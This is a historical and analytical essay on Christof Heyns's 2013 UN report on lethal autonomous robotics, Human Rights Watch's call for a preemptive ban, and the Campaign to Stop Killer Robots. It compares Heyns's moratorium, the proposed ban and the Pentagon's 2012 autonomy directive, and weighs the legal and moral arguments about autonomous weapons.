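# Christof Heyns's 2013 UN report, Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

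## Two reports and a new campaign, 2010 to 2013

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and UN human rights expert, published a report on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, which he called lethal autonomous robotics (LARs). He asked every state to adopt a moratorium, a halt that lasts until a stated condition is met. Five months earlier, Human Rights Watch, an international non-governmental organisation (NGO), had called for a preemptive ban, which is permanent and adopted before anyone uses the weapon. Three days before Heyns's report appeared online, a coalition of NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London to win such a ban.

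Heyns consulted members of that coalition while preparing the report, and they were expecting it when they launched the campaign. This doesn't show that they coordinated the timing with him or that the campaign gave him the subject, which his predecessor had raised at the UN in 2010, two years before the campaign existed.

### The rapporteur and the campaigners

Heyns wrote as special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. Special rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 member states, and their recommendations are not binding. This post covers the right to life, and most of the work does not involve new technology. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) lists the year's other work before turning to robots: a visit to Turkey, public statements on executions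 in Iran and Saudi Arabia, and a lecture on the right to life during demonstrations. New ways of killing people fall within the mandate because the right to life applies in war as well as in peace.

Human Rights Watch had worked on arms treaties before it took up autonomous weapons. *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, credited Human Rights Watch's Arms Division with leading the coalitions behind the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, as well as the effort for a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. States adopted the laser ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. Because they did so before the lasers had blinded soldiers on any battlefield, the ban was the obvious precedent for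 people who wanted to outlaw a weapon that did not yet exist.

Human Rights Watch set out its case against autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report that it published jointly with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Harvard Law School named Bonnie Docherty as the report's lead author. Docherty was both a senior clinical instructor at the clinic and a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch.

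Nine NGOs sat on the campaign's steering committee. Five were international:

- Human Rights Watch
- the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists, ethicists and lawyers
- the Nobel Women's Initiative, whose chair, Jody Williams, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine campaign
- the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which work for the elimination of weapons of mass destruction
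- the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom

The other four were national groups: Article 36 in Britain, the Association for Aid and Relief in Japan, Mines Action Canada, and IKV Pax Christi in the Netherlands. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign and prepared its activity reports, so Human Rights Watch and the campaign are effectively a single source on questions of fact.

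ICRAC was the oldest of the groups working specifically on this problem. Four academics founded it in 2009: the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the ethicist Robert Sparrow. They wrote papers, and Sharkey talked to the press. Sharkey told the assembled NGOs that this had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel" (Wareham, 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*).

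### In, on and out of the loop

Heyns defined LARs as weapon systems that select and engage targets on their own once someone has activated them. He noted that Human Rights Watch and the US Department of Defense both endorsed this definition. Human Rights Watch and the campaign used the term "fully autonomous weapons", popularly "killer robots", for essentially the same thing, though Heyns and the campaigners later asked for different remedies.

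The usual way to describe how much control a person keeps is by position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that ends in an attack:

- With a human in the loop, a person must order each attack. Armed drones work this way: the aircraft may fly itself for hours, but an operator decides to fire.
- With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks while a person watches and can override it.
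- With the human out of the loop, nobody has a part in the individual attack.

Heyns doubted that the middle position would work in practice. A robot may decide in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor cannot access, and an override that comes too late gives the supervisor no control. Heyns wrote that in those conditions the humans are in effect out of the loop and the weapon counts as a LAR. The Pentagon's directive of November 2012, which O'Connell quotes in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, similarly includes human-supervised weapons in its definition of an autonomous weapon system if they can select and engage targets without further human input.

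Even when people are out of the loop, they remain in what Heyns called the "wider loop" because they set the goals, switch the system on and may switch it off. Heyns distinguished autonomy, which does not imply free will here, from automation. A household appliance is automatic because it works in a structured, predictable setting, whereas an autonomous system has to cope with an open one, so its behaviour may be unpredictable.

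The same machine can be human-controlled or autonomous. The guard robots that Samsung Techwin built for the border between the two Koreas detected people with infrared sensors and left the decision to operators, but they also had an "automatic mode". Experts also sometimes classified the same weapon differently. In 2010 the previous rapporteur listed Israel's Harpy, which hunts radar transmitters, among the systems with a man in the loop, while Heyns described it in 2013 as a fire-and-forget autonomous weapon.

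### From Alston's report to the London launch

That predecessor, Philip Alston, gave about a dozen pages to robotic weapons in his *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (23 August 2010) and complained that human rights organisations had ignored them. He had some sympathy with the neglect, because floods in Pakistan and killings in the Democratic Republic of the Congo seemed more pressing, the technical literature was hard to follow, and anything that "smacks of science fiction" looked out of place in a human rights report.

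Alston raised questions that recurred throughout the later debate: who answers for an unlawful killing when a programmer, a commander and a manufacturer all contributed to it, whether a robot can tell a fighter from a civilian in a city, and whether governments will go to war more readily if none of their own soldiers can die. He assumed that engineers could build respect for the law into the new machines if pressed to, and he did not ask anyone to stop developing them. He recommended that the UN Secretary-General convene an expert group to consider safety standards at least as good as those for crewed weapons, reliability tests before deployment, and recording equipment that would let investigators reconstruct a killing. The group could also consider the "fundamental question" of whether lethal force should ever be fully automated.

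Heyns took over the post that year and inherited the proposal. He put it to the General Assembly's human rights committee on 22 October 2010, as Reuters reported in *UN urged to set up panel on ethics of robot weapons* (2010). The phrases Reuters quoted from him appear word for word in Alston's report.

Jody Williams made one of the first calls for a ban in a journal article in April 2011. In March 2012 Article 36 became the first NGO to call for one, as it noted in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). In *Killer robots debate gets serious*, the group acknowledged that it was building on the work of the scholars who had set up ICRAC.

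Heyns began preparing a full report in 2012. According to the University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014), he first met roboticists, soldiers, philosophers and lawyers in Pretoria to "get up to speed" on how the robots worked. New York University's law school hosted a second consultation, with American specialists, in October 2012. Heyns thanked the school's Sarah Knuckey for that consultation. She had also been one of Alston's two principal researchers in 2010.

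On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven NGOs met in New York and agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign's *Our first year of campaigning* (2013) lists them as ICRAC, Article 36, Human Rights Watch, IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash. The Japanese association and the Women's International League joined the steering committee soon afterwards.

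One month later, on 19 November, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic released *Losing Humanity*. They argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the requirements of international humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war. The IHL rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, and the rule of proportionality requires them to hold back where civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain. Human Rights Watch called for a treaty and national laws banning the weapons. On 21 November the US Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomy in weapons, the first public policy on the subject by any government.

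Heyns's third consultation was in February 2013 at the European University Institute in Florence. On 21 March he spoke on LARs at a workshop in Birmingham. British Pugwash's *The ethics of military robotics* (2013) describes the workshop as a meeting of fourteen experts, held from 20 to 22 March, on civilian robots, remotely controlled weapons and autonomous ones. Heyns's UN report is dated 9 April 2013.

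On 22 April the campaign held a conference in London for about 65 people from 30 organisations (the launch statement gives 60 people from 33 organisations). The campaign launched publicly on 23 April, with a news conference in the morning and a talking robot outside Parliament in the afternoon, and launch events continued until 24 April. Heyns was due to be in Mexico on an official visit from 22 April to 2 May and is not on the conference's list of participants. The UN report was available on the Human Rights Council's website from 26 April, according to *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013). The campaign's later retrospective dates the report to a week after the launch, but Wareham's account is closer to the events and gives the exact day.

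### Who influenced whom

The clearest evidence of contact comes from the campaign itself. Wareham wrote that Heyns consulted campaign members while preparing the report and that they gave input "on several occasions", but did not record which members, when, or what they advised. In the acknowledgements, Heyns thanks four research assistants and the hosts in New York and Florence but does not mention the campaign. There is no reason to doubt Wareham, since a rapporteur writing about a weapon would naturally talk to its best-known critics. But this is one sentence from an interested party, and it doesn't show that the advice changed anything.

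Pugwash is a more concrete link. It had helped found the campaign five months before Heyns spoke at a workshop in Birmingham, and John Finney, whose suggestion led to the workshop, represented Pugwash at the London conference. But Heyns spoke at the workshop only nineteen days before the date on his report, which has 92 footnotes and was presumably almost finished by then. The workshop was also not a campaign event. According to British Pugwash's summary, the experts saw an urgent need for more research and ethical assessment.

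In New York on 24 October 2012, five days after the campaign's founding meeting, Heyns sat on a death penalty panel that Human Rights Watch had co-organised. People in this field meet constantly, so being in the same city or acting in the same month is weak evidence of a common plan.

Heyns cited *Losing Humanity* in five footnotes, on the definition, the demand for a ban, distinction, proportionality and accountability. The footnote on the ban also cites a rebuttal by the legal scholar Michael Schmitt. Sharkey, Asaro and Sparrow, three of ICRAC's four founders, appear in twelve footnotes. If the campaign's side shaped Heyns's thinking, it did so more through these academics than through Human Rights Watch. Their influence on the rapporteur's office also predated the campaign, since Alston had cited all three in 2010. *Losing Humanity* in turn cited Alston, so ideas also travelled from the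 UN to the NGOs.

Heyns presented the 2013 report as a continuation of Alston's, writing that it "repeats and strengthens" the proposal for an expert group. The order of events supports this. Heyns had argued for the group in October 2010 and had held two of the three consultations before *Losing Humanity* came out. Asked about the experience in 2014, Heyns credited the Pretoria meeting with "some of my best ideas" and claimed to have learned most from the military.

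But Alston's report does not explain Heyns's call for a moratorium, because it did not propose one. Heyns decided sometime between 2010 and April 2013 that a panel was not enough, and outside advice could have mattered most then. The idea may have come from the campaigners or from the Pentagon. Heyns commended the US directive for imposing "a form of moratorium" and hoped it would help win support for others. Human Rights Watch (2013) also used the word in its statement on the launch, describing the directive as the world's first moratorium on these weapons. Heyns's text is dated earlier, but the two sides had been talking by then, so either could have used the word first.

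Neither Heyns's report nor the campaign's accounts of its first year mention any agreement to time the launch and the report together, and each date can be explained without one. Heyns owed the Human Rights Council an annual report for the session that opened on 27 May, and the text went online a month ahead of it. The campaign launched in April, half a year after its founding and, by its own account, "as planned". Its organisers may well have picked April with the May session in mind, but they could have done that from the UN calendar alone. Close dates alone don't show that two events were connected. The US directive followed *Losing Humanity* by two days, a shorter gap than the one between the launch and the UN report, and two days is hardly enough to write a Pentagon directive in reply.

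The campaigners knew the report was coming. Human Rights Watch briefed diplomats from 13 countries in Geneva on 19 April, and participants in one workshop at the London conference expected "good, strong recommendations" from Heyns. At the same meeting, Brian Wood of Amnesty International promised to press governments to support those recommendations, four days before the public could read them. Wareham did not record whether Wood had seen the text, heard the gist of it or simply trusted Heyns.

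## What the moratorium and the preemptive ban each required

Heyns asked governments to halt most work on LARs until they had agreed what to do about them. Human Rights Watch and the campaign asked governments to ban the weapons permanently. The two demands covered nearly the same weapons, but under Heyns's plan states could later decide to allow some of them.

### The moratorium

Heyns's main recommendation was that the Human Rights Council ask every state to adopt a national moratorium. It would cover "at least" the production, assembly and testing of these weapons, their transfer and acquisition, and their deployment and use. This list was a minimum, so a state could also halt research. The moratoria would last until states had established an internationally agreed framework on the weapons' future. Heyns also made the request to states directly, so no government had to wait for the Council.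 In that request he cites paragraph 114 for the list of activities, which is actually in paragraph 113.

Alongside the moratoria, Heyns wanted the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a high-level panel of members from fields including robotics, military operations and philosophy. The panel would review the technology, assess whether existing law was adequate, propose a framework and publish its report within a year.

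That one-year deadline applied only to the panel. The panel could propose a framework, but states had to agree on one, and the moratoria would continue until they did. Heyns did not specify who would decide that a framework existed, or whether it had to be a treaty. He mentioned several instruments that might regulate LARs, including codes of conduct and information sharing, neither of which is binding. States could therefore have ended the moratoria sooner by agreeing quickly on a loose framework than by spending a decade negotiating a strict one.

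The framework could have turned out to be a ban, a set of restrictions, or permission with conditions. Heyns noted that disarmament treaties include both bans and lesser limits, and that some experts would rather regulate the intent behind a weapon or its use than the technology. He also asked whether states could sort situations into permitted and prohibited ones. He thought a robot that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with IHL, while one that has to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He concluded that those who wish to deploy LARs bear the burden of proving that specific uses should be permitted in particular circumstances, which suggests that he had not already settled on a total ban.

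Heyns's remaining requests were milder. He asked states to be as open as possible about how they review new weapons for legality, and he asked developers to adopt codes of conduct. He asked NGOs to raise awareness, help states bring their procedures into line with the law, and support the panel.

### The ban

*Losing Humanity*, by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, asked all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, both through a legally binding international instrument and through national laws and policies. It also asked them to review any technology or component that could lead to such weapons, starting at the very beginning of development. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots repeated the core demand almost word for word at its launch, calling for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive" ban on the same three activities.

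| | Heyns's moratorium | The preemptive ban |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | LARs, including supervised weapons whose operator cannot really override them | Fully autonomous weapons, including the same supervised weapons |
| Activities covered | At least testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use | Development, production and use |
| Legal form | A separate national moratorium in each state | An international treaty, plus national laws and other measures |
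| Duration | Open-ended but temporary | Permanent |
| What would end it | An internationally agreed framework on LARs | Nothing in the proposal |
| Who acts first | Each state, with or without a call from the Council | States, by national law, by negotiating a treaty, or both at once |

Heyns's list of activities is longer, but it leaves out development, while the campaigners' list leaves out transfer and acquisition. Heyns's moratorium would have stopped a country that built no weapons of its own from buying autonomous ones abroad. The three words of the campaigners' ban, read literally, would have stopped that country only from using them. The campaigners can hardly have wanted this result, since Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for leaving room for exports. Their demand summarised a treaty that nobody had drafted, and the drafters would have had to fill such gaps.

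### What did not differ

Both Heyns and Human Rights Watch included in their definitions weapons with a human on the loop if the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. *Losing Humanity* cites Major Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but also thought that oversight would be ineffective if the operator was a "rubber stamp".

Neither side was trying to outlaw existing military defensive systems, such as the American Phalanx gun, which automatically tracks and shoots at missiles approaching a ship. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) explicitly excludes such systems from the proposed ban, on the ground that they follow a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting and are better described as automatic. Heyns listed Phalanx among existing systems with some degree of autonomy,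 but wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with "full lethal autonomy". That statement is hard to reconcile with his own list, which includes the Israeli Harpy. On a plain reading of his definition, the Harpy selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

The campaigners also had trouble defining the boundary. In the same review, Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would exercise enough judgment over them, and conceded that it was difficult "at this stage" to define the right level concretely. Heyns wrote that bright lines were hard to find in robotics, because development is incremental and the same platform can serve civilian and military purposes. This uncertainty was a bigger problem for the ban, because negotiators would have had to settle what a permanent prohibition covered before anyone signed it. Heyns offered his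 definitions as a starting point, and his panel could have refined them while the moratoria were in force.

Heyns and Human Rights Watch also held similar views on national measures. Heyns wanted states to adopt national moratoria immediately, while international talks went on. Human Rights Watch wrote that domestic measures could serve as "a starting point" for a treaty. A government that halted its own programme in 2013 would have done part of what each had asked.

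### A laboratory with a prototype

Suppose a defence laboratory is working on a ground robot that will find and shoot enemy soldiers without an operator. The laboratory has no production contract, and no army has ordered the robot.

Under the ban, a laboratory developing a fully autonomous weapon would have to stop. But Human Rights Watch explained in a footnote to its review of the US policy that a ban on developing these weapons would not cover all fully autonomous robotics technology. Another team could keep writing navigation software for driverless lorries, even if the same software would also suit the weapon. An inspector would have to establish what the work was for, and looking at the code might not be enough.

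Heyns's moratorium would stop the work later than the ban would. His list doesn't include development, so the engineers could design the robot and write its targeting software. They would have to stop before putting together a prototype, which looks like assembly, or taking it to a firing range, which is certainly testing. Heyns did not define testing, so it is unclear whether a computer simulation counts. On the narrowest reading, the laboratory could finish the design, wait for the international framework, and build the robot soon afterwards if the framework allowed it. Heyns asked for a moratorium on "at least" the activities he listed, so a government could close this gap by adding development to its own moratorium, but it didn't have to.

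Heyns probably left development out of his recommendation on purpose. Earlier in the report, he listed "research (basic or applied) and development" separately from testing among the activities that arms control agreements typically restrict, and his recommendation includes testing but not development. He also wrote that the importance of free scientific study is a strong reason not to regulate research and development. And he asked states to ensure that they complied with the law "at all stages of development" of robotic weapons, which suggests that he expected some development to continue. This last piece of evidence is weaker than it seems, because robotic weapons include remotely controlled drones.

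The UN's press statement on the report was inconsistent about what the moratorium would cover. According to the opening of *UN expert calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots*, the copy hosted by the children's rights organisation CRIN, Heyns called for a global pause in the "development and deployment" of LARs. But the list of activities quoted further down omits development and testing, as well as the report's words "at least". The list could therefore be read as letting a laboratory keep testing a robot it had already built, whereas the opening implies that the laboratory would have to stop work. The report's own list is the better guide to what Heyns wanted, because the report is the text he submitted to the Council.

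### The Pentagon directive

Heyns and Human Rights Watch both called the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of November 2012 a "moratorium," although Human Rights Watch added that officials could waive it.

The word "moratorium" does not occur in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), as the directive is titled. Under its terms, weapons with three kinds of intended use can go through the ordinary approval process:

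- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human operator has selected, may use lethal force.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons may defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but may not select people as targets.
- Autonomous weapons may use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment.

The laboratory's robot fits none of these descriptions. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. For the first approval, they must be satisfied that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" and limits the risk and consequences of failure, that realistic tests are planned, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. For the second, they need the test results, adequate training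 for operators and a completed legal review. If there is an "urgent military operational need", they can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive these requirements, except the legal review.

The Pentagon had not ruled out lethal autonomous robotics (LARs), and "moratorium" overstates what it had done. A moratorium in Heyns's sense halts an activity until states agree on a framework. Under the Pentagon's directive, three officials could let a project proceed at any time, with no international agreement or change in the law. The directive was closer to a licensing system that prohibited projects by default. Heyns's more detailed description, that the directive bans the development and fielding of LARs unless certain procedures are followed, is accurate.

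Gubrud (2012), who was on the campaigners' side, took a much bleaker view. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, posted on ICRAC's website six days after the directive came out, Gubrud wrote that it appeared at first glance to be a "stony rejection" of the call for a ban, because it presumed that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons under certain guidelines. That reading fits the directive's wording at least as well as "moratorium" does. But it gives less weight to the practical obstacle, since a programme manager who needed three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve a project twice had a good reason to build something else.

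Human Rights Watch analysed the directive's waivers at length and warned that the clause on urgent need was open to broad interpretation. Its claim that the directive required a human to be "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force is harder to defend. The directive does not use that phrase, and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is looser and need not mean that a person orders each attack. The same mistake recurred in 2021, when an American colonel who worked on defences against drones said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise the engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the colonel as "simply wrong".

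The directive also had a fixed time limit, which Heyns had not proposed. The Pentagon had to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, or it would expire on 21 November 2022. If it had expired, its special controls on lethal autonomous weapons would have ended, even if states had not agreed on anything to replace them. Human Rights Watch feared that by then the United States might have invested too much in the technology to renew the restrictions, or that rivals might have fielded such weapons first.

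The directive went further than Heyns's list in one respect, since its approval procedure began before formal development, but it fell well short in others. It allowed sales and transfers under existing export procedures, and it bound only the Department of Defense, not the Central Intelligence Agency, which carried out its own drone strikes. To meet Heyns's demand, the United States would have had to extend the restrictions to the whole government and drop the waivers until there was an international framework. The campaigners wanted the prohibition made permanent and absolute, and Human Rights Watch urged the United States to do this and to lead other states towards a treaty.

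The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the earlier version of the directive on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the new version did not radically change the policy. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered a further update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

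## Why Heyns stopped short of a ban

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic rested their case for a ban mainly on four claims:

1. Fully autonomous weapons could not obey IHL.
2. Courts could not fairly hold anyone responsible when such weapons killed unlawfully.
3. Governments would go to war more readily if robots took the risks.
4. Governments had to act early, because they would resist giving up weapons they had already paid for.

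Heyns largely agreed with Human Rights Watch that autonomous weapons could make it easier to go to war and that delaying action was dangerous. He thought the lack of anyone to hold responsible for a robot's actions could be a decisive objection if nobody found a remedy, but he did not accept that robots could never obey IHL. He also gave more weight than Human Rights Watch had to the moral question of whether a machine should decide to kill at all, even if it decides well.

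### Whether robots could obey the laws of war

Human Rights Watch argued that distinguishing civilians from fighters often depends on reading their intentions. Its example was a mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier might recognise her fear and the children's game, while a robot might detect only two armed figures and a third person running towards it.

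Heyns cited Human Rights Watch on this point and added that robots would struggle to recognise that a soldier was wounded or surrendering, and that programmers would struggle to turn the law's loose definition of a civilian into code. Proportionality looked at least as hard to assess. The military value of a target changes during a battle, so the amount of civilian harm that the law tolerates changes too. Lawyers also judge the attacker's decision by what a "reasonable military commander" would have done.

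But Heyns also took the opposing case seriously. Its supporters compared robots with human soldiers, who make mistakes and commit crimes. They argued that robots do not act out of revenge or panic, and do not rape. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot to save his own life, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first. Heyns even raised the possibility that states might be obliged to use robots if the machines complied with IHL better than people did. Some human rights groups had already argued that armies with precision bombs should use them instead of cruder ones. If robots did comply better, a permanent ban could force armies to fight in a way that killed more civilians.

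So he concluded that the answer was "probably less absolute" than always or never, and his two cases show why. A robot that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield does not have to infer hostile intent, because anyone who shoots at it has already shown it, and few civilians are around to be hit by mistake. Even this case is not entirely safe, because a soldier who fires, is hit and then drops his rifle is no longer a lawful target, and Heyns thought a robot would miss that kind of change.

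The civilian with the large piece of metal is harder to tell from a fighter in plain clothes, since a sensor could detect metal in both people's hands. To distinguish them, the robot would have to infer what each means to do from their behaviour and surroundings. A frightened soldier could get this wrong too, and a robot that waited for the first shot might avoid the mistake. But that robot would be following the rule from the easier case, and an army that wanted to attack first could not use such a robot.

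The two cases are enough to refute "never", though they don't show that permitting some uses would be wise. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic replied to arguments of this kind in *Making the Case*, a December 2016 report, writing that narrow hypothetical cases could not justify the weapons because armies that owned them would use them more widely. Heyns himself had given evidence for this when he pointed out that armies first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and that drones had since spread easily beyond recognised battlefields.

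### Who would answer for a killing

Human Rights Watch considered the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot itself, and found that none of them could properly be held responsible. Heyns considered much the same list. A robot has no moral agency, so punishing it is meaningless. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known it was coming and did nothing, or if he failed to punish it afterwards. But it is hard to say what a commander should have known about software he can't understand. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but usually only in a foreign country and often without money.

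If every candidate turned out to be unsuitable, he wrote, the result would be impunity for all use of LARs, and states should treat them as unlawful. This is as strong as anything in *Losing Humanity*. But he went on to list possible remedies:

- assigning responsibility to someone before each use
- fitting the robots with recorders and reviewing the footage of every lethal use
- splitting responsibility between several people
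- amending the rules on command responsibility
- relying more on the responsibility of states than on that of individuals

Recorders would help investigators establish what happened, but not whose fault it was. Assigning responsibility in advance ensures that someone is answerable, but Human Rights Watch objected that it would be unfair to punish an officer for a malfunction he could not have foreseen. State responsibility avoids this problem, because a government can pay compensation without anyone proving an individual's guilt, but it probably deters individuals less than the prospect of prison. Heyns did not argue that any of these remedies would work. He was proposing a panel to study the question, so he needed only to show that it was unresolved.

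### Easier wars and late controls

Heyns's view of how LARs could affect the decision to go to war was close to Human Rights Watch's. He argued that people are reluctant to be killed, to lose relatives and to kill others, and that LARs could weaken all three restraints for the side that owns them. Voters might lose interest in wars that cost them only money. He also rejected the common defence that robots are a cheaper alternative to sending troops, because if the public would not support an invasion, the alternative to using robots may be to use no force.

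Even if robots reduced the deaths in each war, total deaths could rise if governments fought more wars. For example, if robots halved the deaths in a typical conflict but governments fought three times as many, total deaths would rise by half.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, had objected that this reasoning would also condemn precision bombs and every other technology that protects soldiers. Heyns answered that reducing a soldier's risk differs in kind from removing it, and he doubted that "war" was still the right word when one side risks only money. This answer is only partly convincing. A drone's remote pilot is already out of danger, so removing the risk does not require autonomy. Autonomy might make such operations cheaper and possible in more places, but that differs only in degree, and Heyns himself described LARs as taking the problems of drones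 and high-altitude bombing to an extreme.

Heyns based his case for a moratorium on the danger of delay. He cited a dilemma about new technology from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Before people develop a technology, they know too little about its risks to design good rules. Once it is available, the companies and armies that benefit from it can block control. Human Rights Watch relied mainly on the second problem, which favours acting early. The first is a reason not to make an early decision permanent, and a moratorium takes account of both.

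Heyns added that forecasts about LARs could be self-fulfilling, since governments that expect to need LARs will fund them. His proposed moratorium was a weak remedy for this, because governments could have continued to fund research and development while it was in force, and the vested interests he feared could have kept growing.

### Whether a machine should decide to kill

Heyns asked whether it would be "inherently wrong" to let robots decide whom to kill, even if they complied with IHL and saved lives overall. He called this an overriding consideration, because if the practice is unacceptable in principle, no level of technical performance can justify it. The question also applies to enemy soldiers, whom IHL generally allows an army to kill, while the arguments about distinction and proportionality mainly concern civilians.

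The argument for a prohibition in principle is that a person should make each decision to kill and bear its moral burden. Delegating the decision removes a moment when a person might deliberate and hold back. Heyns reported ICRAC co-founder Peter Asaro's view that IHL implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force. On this view, every death caused by a machine's own decision is an arbitrary killing, which human rights law forbids. Heyns also observed that people let machines judge whether a ball is out but not who wins a court case.

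One objection is that people in war often deliberate little before using force. A gun crew shelling a map reference may know nothing about the people there. Heyns limited his claim to cases where deliberation is feasible, which meets the objection but narrows the argument. His historical evidence is weaker. He suggested that the leaders who founded the UN did so because they had personally made the central decisions of the world wars, and he linked this to nearly seventy years without another global war. Nuclear deterrence is at least as plausible an explanation.

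Heyns treated it as an open question whether letting machines kill people is inherently wrong, but then seemed to answer it. He wrote that because machines have no morals and cannot die, they should not have "life and death powers over humans". If that was his conclusion, it is hard to explain why he called for a moratorium rather than a ban. An international framework could not make an inherently wrong practice acceptable, and nobody would need to study whether particular uses were safe.

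He may have been describing only other people's beliefs, since the passage begins by attributing the approach to "the belief" that a human must decide. But the summary at the front of the report makes the same statement about life and death without attributing it to anyone, as a reason why deployment "may be unacceptable". Heyns probably leaned towards prohibition but did not think the matter was his to settle, since he wanted philosophers on the panel that would consider it.

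### The burden of proof and the problem of restriction

While the question stayed open, Heyns left the burden of proof with those who wanted the weapons and warned that they would need considerable proof. An army would have to defend a particular use of its robot, such as returning fire in open country, rather than show that the robot was accurate on average. Success in open country would not justify using the same robot in a city.

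This is stricter than existing law. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but the state does the review itself and need not disclose the result. Heyns would have reversed the presumption that a new weapon is lawful, although he did not say who would judge the proof. A ban would have been stricter still, because no evidence about a particular use could have justified an exception.

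Heyns also doubted that regulating the technology itself would work. A rule about hardware or software would cover harmless machines or miss dangerous ones, so he found the argument for regulating intent or use strong. This doesn't clearly favour a moratorium, or even restrictions, over a ban. Heyns raised the problem as a difficulty with restricting LARs, and a simple prohibition on letting machines decide to kill might be easier to state than a long list of permitted designs. Asaro, one of the two writers he cited for the argument, wanted a ban.

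### Critics who opposed a ban

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was the best-known advocate of the idea that robots might behave better than soldiers. Heyns discussed Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", a program that checks a robot's decision to fire against rules drawn from international humanitarian law and the army's orders before the weapon fires. The program blocks any attack that would break one of these rules.

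In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a July 2013 article, Arkin supported Heyns's call for a moratorium but opposed a ban. He thought research might save civilian lives and a ban would end that research too soon. He expected the robots to work alongside soldiers on narrow tasks such as clearing buildings, and did not want armies to deploy them until they could meet the legal standard.

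Arkin's moratorium could end once engineers had shown that the robots obeyed the law at least as well as soldiers, but Heyns's would last until states had agreed on a framework, even if the robots tested well. Arkin's governor also depends on accurate information. If the sensors mistake a farmer for a fighter, a governor that works correctly will still apply the rules for attacking fighters.

Heyns also objected to using the average soldier as the standard. Soldiers can be depraved, but they can also show mercy that the law does not require. An army that replaced them with machines built to meet the legal minimum would lose both their worst conduct and their best. Arkin could fairly answer that surviving because a robot did not panic is worth more to civilians than a small chance of mercy. In 2013 nobody had the data to show which effect was larger.

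Anderson and Waxman opposed both a ban and an international halt. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the Hoover Institution in 2013, they argued that automation would arrive in small steps, so no treaty could fix the point at which a weapon became forbidden. They also expected some states to cheat or refuse to sign. They wanted the United States to develop and publish its own standards and review procedures, and to persuade its allies to adopt similar ones. They thought that insisting on holding an individual responsible could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians.

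Heyns agreed that the development was incremental but drew the opposite lesson, because small steps could lead states "almost unnoticeably" into grave danger. Although he had praised the Pentagon's directive, he described national weapons reviews, which depend on good faith, as "internal introspection, not external inspection". He also expected the weapons to spread to states whose programming complied with IHL to varying degrees, and to armed groups that would ignore the rules. National standards would do little about either. Anderson and Waxman's strongest point was that a treaty needs the consent of the states most able to build the weapons.

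### How Heyns and the campaign changed their positions

Heyns later favoured a ban on weapons without meaningful human control, a phrase Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. It means roughly that a person understands the weapon and its surroundings well enough to make a real decision about the attack. In April 2014 he was still asking the Human Rights Council to stay involved in the subject, with attention to the rights to life and dignity.

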